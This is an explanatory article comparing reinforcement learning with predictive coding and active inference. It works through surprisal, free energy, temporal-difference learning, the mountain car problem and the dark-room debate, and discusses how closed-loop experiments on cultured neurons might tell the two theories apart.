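# Learning by minimising surprise and learning by maximising reward: theory and tests in simple agents and cultured neurons

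## Two accounts of learning: prediction error and reward

Reinforcement learning and predictive coding are two theories of how an agent improves with experience. The agent may be an animal, a robot, a computer program or a dish of living neurons wired to a computer. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, as it acts, and learns to act in ways that maximise the total reward. In predictive coding, which uses no reward, the agent has a model of what produces its sensory input. It predicts that input and corrects the model using the difference between the predicted and actual input. Active inference extends predictive coding to behaviour. The agent also acts on the world to make its input match the model's predictions.

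The two theories developed separately. Reinforcement learning's central method, temporal-difference learning, comes from work that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1988. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known predictive coding model, a simulation of the visual cortex, in 1999. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later built the free-energy principle, a general theory of perception, learning and action, around a closely related idea. Researchers have since applied both approaches to neurons grown in dishes. The two are hard to tell apart in these experiments because both make learning depend on prediction errors. They differ in what the agent predicts and in how it responds when a prediction is wrong.

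### Surprisal and generative models

Surprisal puts a number on how improbable an observation was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the observation:

surprisal = −ln P(observation)

An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, 0.01 gives 4.61, and certainty gives zero. Because surprisal is logarithmic, the values for independent observations add up, so two tosses of a fair coin have a surprisal of 0.69 nats each and 1.39 together. The probability comes from the agent's model, so the same event can have a different surprisal for different agents. An agent can have low surprisal in a situation that is bad for it if its model gave that situation a high probability.

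This model is a generative model, a probabilistic description of how hidden causes produce the input. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, write it as the product of the probability of each hidden cause before any observation (the prior) and the probability of the observation given that cause (the likelihood). For example, a listener in a dark house has a cat that is in on half of all evenings. The listener hears a noise with probability 0.9 when the cat is in and 0.1 when it is out. These numbers fully specify a generative model. The probability of a noise is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.69 nats.

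To get that figure, the listener had to add up over every cause that might have produced the noise. This sum takes one line with two causes but becomes an integral when the causes are continuous. In *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, Bogacz (2017) points out that such integrals would be hard for a simple biological system to compute, and that even mathematicians resort to computationally intensive numerical methods for them. Predictive coding avoids the integral.

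### Predictive coding

In Rao and Ballard's network, each level predicts the activity of the level below and sends the prediction down through feedback connections. The level below subtracts the prediction from its actual activity and sends the difference, the prediction error, back up. The higher level then revises its estimate to reduce the error. The errors also change the connections, more slowly, so that later predictions start out more accurate. Rao and Ballard trained a three-level network on small patches of five natural images. The connections of the lowest units came to resemble oriented edges and bars, the features that many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

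The trained network also reproduced endstopping, a puzzling effect seen in many visual neurons. These neurons fire strongly at a short bar and weakly at a longer one that extends past their own patch of the visual field. In the network, the units carrying prediction errors behaved this way. Edges in natural scenes usually continue beyond a small patch, so the level above predicts a long bar well, leaving little error, but predicts an isolated short bar poorly. Of the 32 error units, 28 showed endstopping, and only 5 still did after Rao and Ballard disconnected the feedback. The simulation shows that prediction errors could produce the effect, but not that they do so in a real cortex. Rao and Ballard allowed that inhibition between neighbouring cells might account for some of it.

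A single estimate is simple enough to work out by hand. In Bogacz's set-up an animal estimates one quantity, the size of a piece of food, from one noisy reading. Let the sizes be deviations from the average, so that the animal expects 0 before it looks, with a variance of 1. The reading is 2, also with a variance of 1. Call the estimate φ. Two errors bear on it:

prior error = (φ − 0) / 1

sensory error = (2 − φ) / 1

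The network changes φ at a rate equal to the sensory error minus the prior error. It starts at φ = 0, where the sensory error is 2 and the prior error is 0. If each step changes φ by a tenth of the rate, φ rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. The rise slows until φ settles at 1, where both errors equal 1 and cancel. The sum of their squares is then 2, compared with 4 at φ = 0 or φ = 2.

Dividing each error by its variance gives the more reliable source more influence on the estimate. The estimate would have settled at 0.4 if the reading's variance had been 4, and at 1.6 if the prior's variance had been 4 instead. *Perceptual multistability* (2025), a review of ambiguous perception in psychiatric disorders, states the rule as follows: the new estimate is the prior mean plus a prediction error weighted by precision, which is the inverse of variance. This holds when the reading is proportional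 to the thing estimated. Bogacz also works through an example where the reading is not proportional, because reflected light grows with the square of the food's size. With an expected size of 3 and a light reading of 2, the same two-error procedure settles near 1.6.

Learning uses the same errors over a longer period. At rest, the prior error in the hand-worked example is 1, meaning the food seems bigger than the animal expected. Bogacz's rule shifts the prior mean in proportion to that error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next expectation is 0.1 instead of 0, and a second reading of 2 carries slightly less surprisal, 2.17 nats instead of 2.27 (calculated from probability densities, since size is continuous). The connection that turns the estimate into a prediction changes by the product of the sensory error and the estimate. In the simple version of the network, the change in each synapse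 depends only on its own strength and the activity of the two neurons it joins, so no outside teacher has to supply the right answer.

### Variational free energy and active inference

The network in the example settled on a single best value. A fuller treatment keeps a whole distribution of beliefs about the hidden cause, and *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes the minimising of variational free energy as the full-distribution version of Rao and Ballard's scheme. Write s for the hidden cause, o for the observation, and Q(s) for the agent's current beliefs about the cause. Variational free energy is

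F = average over Q of [ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

The agent can compute this, because it needs only its own beliefs and its own generative model. And since P(o, s) = P(s | o) × P(o), the expression splits into

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

The last term is the surprisal. The other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's beliefs are from those Bayes' theorem would give, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, and the agent can lower this bound without computing the surprisal itself. (Bogacz uses F for the negative of free energy and maximises it, which is equivalent.) *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, shows that under Gaussian assumptions free energy reduces to the squared prediction errors, each divided by its variance, plus terms for the variances. Reducing these errors in the hand-worked estimate therefore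 lowered free energy.

In the cat example, suppose the listener hears a noise but still believes the cat is equally likely to be in or out. Free energy is then 1.20 nats, which is 0.51 above the surprisal. Bayes' theorem puts the probability that the cat is in at 0.9. If the listener adopts this belief, free energy falls to 0.69 nats, equal to the surprisal, which has not changed. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) states the general point that perception alone leaves surprisal constant, while action can change it by changing what the agent observes.

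To get below 0.69 nats, the listener has to change either the model or the input. If the cat is in on nine evenings out of ten, the listener can raise the prior probability that it is in to 0.9. A noise then has a probability of 0.82 and a surprise of 0.20 nats, but the surprise of silence rises to 1.71 nats. On a silent evening the listener might revise the model again, or might open the door and call the cat in, which makes a noise likely. Calling the cat is a simple example of active inference. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) divides the possibilities into three, which are changing beliefs (perception), changing the parameters of the generative model (learning) and changing the world (action). The first two are both changes inside the agent, and only action changes the input.

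The listener calls the cat because the model gives noise a high probability; the calculation has no term for whether noise is good. To make an active-inference agent pursue a goal, a designer therefore writes the goal into the model, as something the agent expects to observe or a state it expects to be in. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) solved the mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning problem, without any reward. Agents that plan several steps ahead rank their options by a related score, expected free energy.

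### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the goal arrives from outside, as the reward. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its rule for choosing, which may involve chance, is its policy. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. In the notation of *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026), the return from time t is

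R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes at once, 0.9 if it comes a step later and 0.81 after two steps. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect, on average, from that state onwards under its current policy. A state that pays nothing can still have a high value if it leads to states that pay.

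An agent could learn values by waiting until the end of each attempt and comparing its estimates with the return it actually got. This is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After every step it compares the old estimate with a better-informed one, made up of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state just reached. The difference is the temporal-difference error, the form that the reward prediction error takes in these algorithms:

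δ = reward + γ V(next state) − V(state)

The agent then moves the old estimate towards the new one by a fraction α of the difference between them, where α is the learning rate. Suppose a state has an estimated value of 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 1, and nothing of value follows. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. The next visit raises it to 0.595. After many visits it nears 1, and the reward then produces almost no error, so learning almost stops. If the reward then fails to arrive, the error is about −1 and the value starts to fall.

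Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the gain in speed with a drive home. A commuter leaves the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes, finds rain on reaching the car and raises the forecast for the whole journey to 40, and gets home after 43. A temporal-difference learner moves the first forecast from 30 towards 40 at the car, whereas a Monte Carlo learner waits until arrival and moves it towards 43. Later in the drive, the commuter leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes, but ten minutes later is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. The temporal-difference learner immediately shifts the 15 towards 20, the ten minutes elapsed plus the 10 still expected, while the Monte Carlo learner waits until the commuter is home and shifts it towards the actual figure of 23.

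A table of values works only while the states are few. Deep reinforcement learning puts an artificial neural network in place of the table, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that temporal-difference learning remains the engine underneath. Three of its algorithms are standard:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return that each available action will bring in each state, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.
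- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates values, and makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the critic's estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can shift in any one update.

*PARL* (2025), a paper on language models as reinforcement learning agents, gives the critic's comparison in A2C as r + γV(next state) − V(state), which is again the temporal-difference error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes PPO as model-free, meaning that the agent learns from its interactions without building a model of how the environment works. DQN and A2C are also model-free, but an active-inference agent cannot be, because it would have no surprisal to lower without a generative model.

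### Two kinds of error

The critic in an actor-critic agent works much like predictive coding, in that it adjusts its estimates to bring its prediction errors towards zero. The actor uses the same errors to make actions more frequent if they led to a positive error and less frequent if they led to a negative one, so the error has to indicate whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

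A reward prediction error is a single signed number, and the sign shows whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* reviews the brain chemical most closely associated with reward and identifies this sign as the feature that distinguishes reward prediction errors from sensory and motor errors. A sensory prediction error is a vector with one entry for each input channel. If an agent predicts activity of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on three channels and receives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the error is (+0.7, 0, −0.8). These entries also have signs, but a plus means that the channel received more input than predicted, and the agent cannot tell from it whether to repeat what it just did. The vector does show which channels the agent predicted wrongly, unlike a reward error of −0.5.

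Neuroscientists often use a cruder version, the unsigned error, which records only the size of the mismatch. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* distinguishes unsigned perceptual errors, which update a model of the world, from signed reward errors, which can also set the direction of learning and mark an outcome as good or bad. Researchers have not settled which version sensory neurons carry. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors*, a study of the primary visual cortex, lists three candidates: the difference between predicted and actual input, the size of the surprise alone, and an amplified copy of the unexpected input. A striped pattern at either of two places along a corridor drew a stronger response when it was unexpected, but this finding by itself is consistent with all three.

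Reward errors and sensory errors can occur separately. An animal that expects apple juice and gets orange juice it likes equally well has a sensory error but no reward error. In many training procedures, however, the good outcomes are also the predictable ones, and an agent that follows reward will learn the same behaviour as an agent that avoids surprise. An experiment meant to decide between the two accounts therefore has to separate the two kinds of error.

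### Neurons on a microelectrode array

Cultured neurons have no eyes or muscles, so an experimenter has to provide substitutes for both. A culture is a layer of living neurons in a dish, grown from rodent tissue or human stem cells. An organoid is a small three-dimensional clump of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Either can sit on a microelectrode array, a surface covered with tiny electrodes. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) date the technique to the 1970s in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. Isomura and colleagues grew cortical cells from rat embryos in a dish with 64 electrodes in its floor, each able to stimulate and record. After about ten days the cells had formed a network that fired spontaneously and responded clearly to electrical pulses.

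The experimenter stimulates the culture with brief pulses, encoding information in the choice of electrodes and in the rate or timing of the pulses. Reading the culture takes more work because each electrode picks up a voltage that mixes the activity of nearby cells with noise. Software typically keeps the frequencies between 300 and 6,000 hertz, which contain the spikes (the brief electrical impulses neurons use to signal), then subtracts noise common to all the channels and, if the experiment requires it, sorts the spikes by neuron.

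In an open-loop experiment, the stimulation does not depend on what the neurons do. In one such design, reservoir computing, experimenters leave the culture's connections untrained and train a separate program to compute answers from the culture's responses, although Patel and colleagues note that the connections may change anyway. In a closed-loop experiment, the neurons' activity changes the stimulation they receive next. A program counts the spikes on electrodes that the experimenter has designated as outputs, translates the counts into a move in a simulated world, calculates the move's effect, and converts that effect into new pulses. DishBrain, a system in which cultures played a simplified version of the video game Pong, works this way.

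The two theories are hard to tell apart in a neuron culture. The program defines what counts as a move and what counts as success, but it sends the cells only stimulation or no stimulation. A pulse that an experimenter labels "reward" is also sensory input, which can be more or less predictable. Patel and colleagues argue that rewards for a culture are hard to calibrate because no ready-made reward function is accessible in the dish. Active inference can do without one, but they add that claims about which biological mechanism drove the learning may then be hard to interpret or falsify. One helpful control is a culture that receives similar stimulation on a schedule unconnected to its own activity. If it changes as much as a culture whose activity affects its stimulation, the consequences of the neurons' activity probably had little to do with the change.

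### Plasticity

Lasting learning in a culture requires plasticity, a durable change in the strength of connections caused by the neurons' activity. Under Hebbian plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the order of firing also matters. In its most studied form, the synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell and weakens if it fires shortly after. Homeostatic plasticity scales a cell's connections up or down to keep overall firing rates steady.

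Both theories can use Hebbian change, so observing it does not favour either. The learning rules in Bogacz's predictive coding network are Hebbian, and the model that Isomura and colleagues fitted to their rat neurons combines a Hebbian rule with a homeostatic one. The actor in an actor-critic network can learn by a similar rule with one more factor, the reward prediction error, which determines whether recent joint activity strengthens or weakens a connection. There is evidence for such a three-factor rule in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, where dopamine supplies the third factor. The neurons that release this dopamine are in the midbrain, so a culture of cortical cells would normally lack them, and an experimenter who wants such a reward signal has to provide a substitute.

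Homeostatic plasticity causes a different problem. A culture stimulated heavily for a long time may weaken its connections and respond differently afterwards, whether or not its activity affected the stimulation it received.

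## Reaching a goal without a reward: the mountain car, and what the two accounts predict differently

In the mountain car problem, a car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to park near the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly. The car has to reverse up the opposite hill first and use the momentum it gains coming down. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, a later paper on the same problem, puts the valley floor at position −0.5 and the parking place at position 1. At position 0, the slope pushes back with a force of 1, which is the most the engine can produce.

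The problem is awkward for a reward-driven agent because the useful first move is away from the goal. *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* describes a version in which the agent receives a reward only at the top of the hill. If the agent's estimated values start at zero, every temporal-difference error is zero until the car first reaches the top by chance, so the agent learns nothing before then.

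### How the agent learned the route

Friston and colleagues gave their agent no reward. Instead, they altered the valley by adding an artificial force that depended on the car's position and velocity. They adjusted this force until a car left to itself would end up at the parking place and stay there. In the altered valley, a car starting near the bottom rolled up the left-hand hill, rolled back and settled at the top of the right-hand one.

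The agent spent 16 training trials in the altered valley with the car's engine off. On each trial the experimenters pushed the car with a random force, and the agent sensed the car's position and velocity, with a little noise, as the car left the parking place and came back. The agent's generative model already had the right form of equation for the car's motion. The agent learned only the coefficients, by reducing free energy. The learned coefficients roughly matched the ones the experimenters had used, so the agent now expected the car to travel to the parking place, by way of the left-hand hill where necessary.

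For the test, Friston and colleagues removed the artificial force, switched on the engine and stopped the agent from learning. The agent's model predicts only motion and does not include the engine. A separate rule adjusts the engine's force to reduce the sensory prediction error. Suppose the model predicts a leftward acceleration of 0.6 while the car is at rest on the valley floor. The sensed acceleration is 0, so the error is 0.6, and the rule increases the leftward force until the sensed motion matches the prediction. These continuous corrections took the car up the left-hand hill, back through the valley and up to the parking place. The engine then had to keep pushing gently, because without the artificial force a parked car slides back down. A simulated wind hardly changed the route, because the engine cancelled the motion that the model had not predicted.

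When Friston and colleagues lowered the precision of the agent's expectations (its confidence in them), the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. At lower precision it kept rocking near the bottom, and at the lowest it stopped resisting gravity. They compare this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease and suggest that dopamine signals the precision of predictions, whereas reinforcement learning accounts usually treat it as a reward prediction error. The simulation cannot settle which account of dopamine is right, because it simply represents dopamine as the precision setting.

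### Where the goal came from

Friston and colleagues built the goal into the simulation as a prior. They chose the distribution of positions and velocities they wanted, a bell curve centred on the parking place, and worked out a force that would produce it. The agent then learned to expect that distribution through training. They acknowledge the complaint that they had "done all the hard work" by building the training environment, and allow that it may be true. They reply that getting the car to the top was the experimenters' goal, and that the agent only had to learn a model.

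The complaint does limit what the 16 trials can show about speed, because this agent experienced the detour passively during training, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to discover it. The study shows that an agent can reach a goal without a reward signal or estimates of value, provided that something has given it suitable expectations. It does not show that animals or neurons work this way, because a well-trained reward maximiser would also back up the left-hand hill. An experimenter could retrain a reinforcement learner by moving the reward, but would have to expose the active-inference agent to a new training environment.

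Later versions supplied the goal in other ways. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* gave the agent a cost function, and the car found the parking place almost immediately. *What is value* assumed that the agent had already learned how its world worked and only had to infer what to do within a single trial.

Stopping the agent's learning before the test also kept its goal from changing. If the agent had continued to learn in the ordinary valley, it could have come to expect cars to roll to the bottom instead. A prior can serve as a goal only if the agent acts to fulfil it before evidence changes it.

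### Expected free energy

The mountain car agent corrected its motion from moment to moment and never compared plans. An agent that plans needs to score each course of action before seeing the results, and in active inference this score is the expected free energy, G. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split it into two terms, which for a single future step are

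G(plan) = − average of ln P̃(o) − average of KL[Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s)]

Both averages are taken over the observations the agent predicts under a plan, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest G. P̃(o) is the probability of an observation under the agent's preferences, so the first term is the average surprisal under those preferences. The second term is the expected information gain. Q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden cause before the observation and Q(s | o) is its belief afterwards, so the divergence measures how much the observation would change that belief. This term is subtracted, so more informative plans have a lower G.

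The listener in the dark house again thinks the cat is equally likely to be in or out, and can sit and listen or put on headphones that block all sound. Listening yields an expected 0.368 nats of information about the cat, and wearing the headphones yields none. If the listener has no preference between noise and silence, the preference term is 0.693 for both plans. Listening then scores 0.693 − 0.368 = 0.325, which is lower than the headphones' score of 0.693, so the listener chooses to listen.

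Suppose the listener likes quiet, and the preferred distribution gives silence a probability of 0.8. The preference term for listening rises to 0.916, because a noise is likely on half of the evenings, and G is 0.548. The headphones guarantee silence, and their G is 0.223, so the listener puts them on and never finds out about the cat. Preferences and information are both measured in nats, so the agent can weigh them against each other without a separate exploration setting, although whoever writes the preferences decides how much each counts.

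### Writing a reward as a prior

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active-inference agent chooses the same actions as a reward maximiser. They start by turning a reward function into a preference distribution over states:

C(s) ∝ exp(β R(s))

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and β sets how strongly the agent favours high rewards. For three states with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, β = 1 gives preferred probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while β = 5 gives the best state more than 0.99. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best state approaches 1, or is shared equally among states that tie for best. The conversion also works backwards, since the logarithm of a preference can serve as a reward. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) treats choosing a preference distribution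 as equivalent to designing a reward function.

Da Costa and colleagues write expected free energy in a different form:

G(plan) = KL[Q(s) ‖ C(s)] + average of H[P(o | s)]

The first term, risk, is the gap between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe in each state. H is entropy, the average surprisal of an outcome under its own probabilities. If the agent can see its state directly, ambiguity is zero and only risk remains.

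They proved that in the limit of large β, the sequence of actions with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers its current state exactly. If several sequences earn the same reward, the agent favours those that keep its future states varied and its observations informative, whereas a plain reward maximiser is indifferent.

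The best fixed sequence of actions may be worse than a plan that adapts to what the agent observes. Suppose a left turn leads to a machine that pays out 60% of the time, whatever the agent does next. A right turn leads at random to one of two rooms, which the agent can tell apart. A red button always pays in one room, and a blue button always pays in the other. An agent that fixes both moves in advance turns left, because it expects to be paid only half the time after a right turn, while an agent that can wait to see the room before choosing a button turns right and is always paid.

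The standard form of active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can make this mistake. Da Costa and colleagues proved that it matches the best policy when the agent plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further ahead. A newer form, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. It matches the best policy over any finite number of steps. In practice it usually relies on approximate inference, so a poor estimate of the current state can lead to poor choices.

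These results mean that success on a rewarded task is poor evidence for either theory. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active-inference agents often perform about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, as one would expect if designers had written the benchmark's reward into the agents' preferences. However, the proofs cover how an agent chooses when it already knows its world, and two agents that end up making similar choices may have learned in very different ways.

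The agents can also choose differently at moderate values of β, when the information term still counts. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) argues that conventional learning schemes cannot reproduce this term. Information gain depends on what the agent currently believes, so the same observation can provide a lot of information early on and none later, and no fixed mapping from observations to actions can capture that. The argument works against a simple model-free agent but is weaker against reinforcement learning as a whole, because a designer can include the agent's beliefs in its state, or add an information bonus to the reward, as some existing methods do. Da Costa and colleagues call such bonuses ad hoc and say that exploration emerges naturally from expected free energy.

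### Whether the information term follows from the principle

Millidge and colleagues dispute that it emerges naturally. The usual justification for expected free energy is that an agent which always minimises free energy must also expect to minimise it in the future, and should choose its plans accordingly. They carried this out literally, by taking the formula for variational free energy, making it depend on a plan and averaging over the observations still to come. The result differs from expected free energy in one place:

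Free energy of the future = average of [ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy = average of [ln Q(s) − ln P̃(o, s)]

The top line uses the agent's belief after the observation, and the bottom line uses its belief before. This change reverses the sign of the information gain. The free energy of the future is the sum of the information gain and a term for how badly the agent predicts its observations, so an agent that minimises it is penalised for changing its beliefs. For the listener with no preference about noise, the prediction term is 0.325 and the information gain is 0.368 if it listens, and they are 0.693 and 0 if it wears the headphones. Both plans total 0.693, so the listener has no reason to find out about the cat.

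Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploratory term is built into the definition. They also note that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprisal, as variational free energy is on present surprisal. Expected free energy is normally below expected surprisal, so lowering it does not necessarily lower expected surprisal. They do not object to curious agents, but they propose a different objective, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants. This objective keeps the information gain term and reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the observation has arrived.

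Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes expected free energy as explicitly constructed to produce information-seeking, and notes that it lacks the general form of a variational free energy. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* examines four common formulations of expected free energy and finds a setting that justifies its basic definition, but only two of the four hold in that setting. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) observes that existing planners minimise expected free energy with special search procedures, whereas under the free-energy principle plans should arise from inference, and it aims to close this gap. Evidence that an animal seeks information would therefore support expected free energy as a description of its choices, but would not show that the animal minimises surprise.

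### The dark room

One objection is that an agent that acts only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room will surprise it. Animals instead explore and play, and most find long confinement unpleasant. Friston and colleagues had already responded to this objection in the mountain car paper. They said that staying in the dark room was a nice description of going to bed, but that nobody can stay in bed indefinitely, because hunger and thirst eventually bring surprises.

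Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) gave a fuller reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Their reply depends on the difference between the entropy of the sensory input, H(s), and the average surprise of that input for an agent with a particular model, H(s | m). Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.04 and each of four daytime scenes a probability of 0.24. A room that is always dark has an entropy of 0, and a meadow where the four scenes are equally common has an entropy of 1.39 nats, so an agent that minimised only entropy would choose the room. But for this animal each moment of darkness has a surprisal of 3.22 nats and each scene in the meadow only 1.43, so it minimises surprise by leaving the room. An animal adapted to caves would minimise surprise by staying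 in the dark.

Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, objects that this makes the principle fit almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, all looking at a pink blob. All are built to minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob more sharply. Another finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern suits its model, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. No one could predict which of these to expect from knowing only that the robots minimise surprise. Friston answers that one model will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer will select it. Clark, the philosopher, replies that someone still has to specify the robot's job and the period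 over which to take the average.

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection. They argue that hunger would not make a surprise minimiser leave a dark room, because hunger in an empty room gets steadily worse and is therefore easy to predict. The remaining reply is that animals predict their own behaviour, including that they will not linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think this is either false, since people do not obviously make such predictions, or trivially true, since a theorist could explain dancing by saying that people predict they will not stand still. They compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation explains nothing because it fits any behaviour.

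They also ask why a thirsty agent should act at all. If it predicts that it is drinking when it is not, it could fetch water or drop the prediction, which is often easier. Theorists might make the prediction impossible to revise, but people on a hunger strike or a religious fast seem to revise what they expect to eat and drink. The mountain car study avoided this difficulty by switching learning off before the test.

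Two replies appeared the same year. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, say that organisms hold optimistic predictions, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine, and that the precision of a prediction determines whether the organism acts on it or gives it up. In a hunger striker, a social expectation has temporarily become more precise than the bodily one. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, appeal to curiosity. An agent that minimises surprise over a long period should accept some surprise now to learn about its world and predict better later. They write that the information-seeking terms arise naturally from the mathematics. But that spring, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who wrote this reply with Seth, had argued that free energy alone does not produce these terms.

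In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answered by imagining a more comfortable room, where a drip and a thermostat keep every bodily variable at its expected level. They doubt that anyone would stay there either. A theorist could add optimistic predictions of seeing friends and going hiking, but only by already knowing what the person wants. Pessimistic predictions are even harder for the theory to explain. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to intervene, but an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more. In a separate comment, the philosopher Colin Klein writes that a theory can match behaviour and still be wrong about how motivation works in the brain.

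The 2012 reply answers the dark-room objection in its simplest form, because the free-energy principle does not require animals to minimise the entropy of their input. But the principle then predicts very little until someone specifies the model. Van de Cruys and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that the theory makes testable claims once the organism, its niche and its initial expectations are defined. An experimenter therefore has to fix those expectations before seeing the behaviour. This is easy in a simulation, and SMiRL, a method that trains simulated agents to keep their observations familiar, comes close to testing the objection directly. It is harder with a dish of neurons, because nobody knows their expectations in advance.

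### Two levers

A choice between two levers shows how much depends on the prior. Lever A always produces a tone. Lever B produces food 80% of the time and silence the other 20%. The agent knows these probabilities and can tell the three outcomes apart.

A's outcome has an entropy of 0, and B's has an entropy of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats. An agent that minimises only the entropy of its input presses A and never gets food. If food has a reward of 1 and the other outcomes 0, the expected reward is 0 for A and 0.8 for B, so a reward maximiser presses B.

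For active inference, suppose the preferred distribution gives food a probability of 0.9 and the tone and silence 0.05 each. This corresponds to the same reward function with β = 2.89. The outcomes are fully visible, so G reduces to the risk term. For A it is ln(1/0.05) = 3.00. For B it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.18. The agent presses B, although B is the less predictable lever.

| Rule | Lever A | Lever B | Choice |
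| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest entropy of input (nats) | 0 | 0.50 | A |
| Highest expected reward | 0 | 0.80 | B |
| Lowest G, food preferred at 0.9 | 3.00 | 0.18 | B |
| Lowest G, all outcomes preferred equally | 1.10 | 0.60 | B |
| Lowest G, tone preferred at 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.50 | A |

If the agent prefers all three outcomes equally, it still presses B. Its preferences favour neither lever, so it chooses B for its 0.50 nats of entropy, which would count against B under bare entropy minimisation. If the agent prefers silence and the tone equally, it switches to A only when the preferred probability of food falls to about half that of the tone.

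If a hungry animal presses B, that therefore rules out only bare entropy minimisation. A better test would use an animal that has eaten its fill and is indifferent to all three outcomes. The entropy minimiser still presses A, the reward maximiser has no reason to prefer either lever, and the active-inference agent presses B. That last prediction depends on the animal really being indifferent, which the experimenter would have to check some other way, for example by offering each outcome with certainty.

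### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Suppose an experimenter follows one action with harmless but unpredictable stimulation and another with a fixed pattern of the same strength. An agent that simply avoids surprise should come to favour the action followed by the fixed pattern. If neither stimulus has any value, a reward learner has no reward errors and its behaviour should not change. In the mountain car paper, Friston and colleagues similarly suggested that punishments such as foot shocks work by being surprising. DishBrain used unpredictable stimulation after misses in Pong. It is difficult to establish that such stimulation is neutral, because unpredictable pulses may also be more numerous, spread over more electrodes or more disruptive to ongoing activity. Any of these differences could change behaviour whether or not predictability matters. The prediction is also less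 clear for an agent that minimises expected free energy, since it may seek out unpredictable input that is informative.

A more demanding test is to reverse the feedback, so that predictable stimulation follows errors and unpredictable stimulation follows successes. A surprise minimiser should then learn to make errors. If the culture still improved at the task, that would be strong evidence against surprise avoidance as the cause. If it did learn to make errors, the experimenter could rule out a built-in tendency to succeed, but not the possibility that predictable stimulation is itself a reward for the neurons. A theorist can always use the conversion in Da Costa and colleagues to describe a preference for predictable input as a reward function. The experimenter would have to fix the reward function beforehand from other measurements to tell the two descriptions apart.

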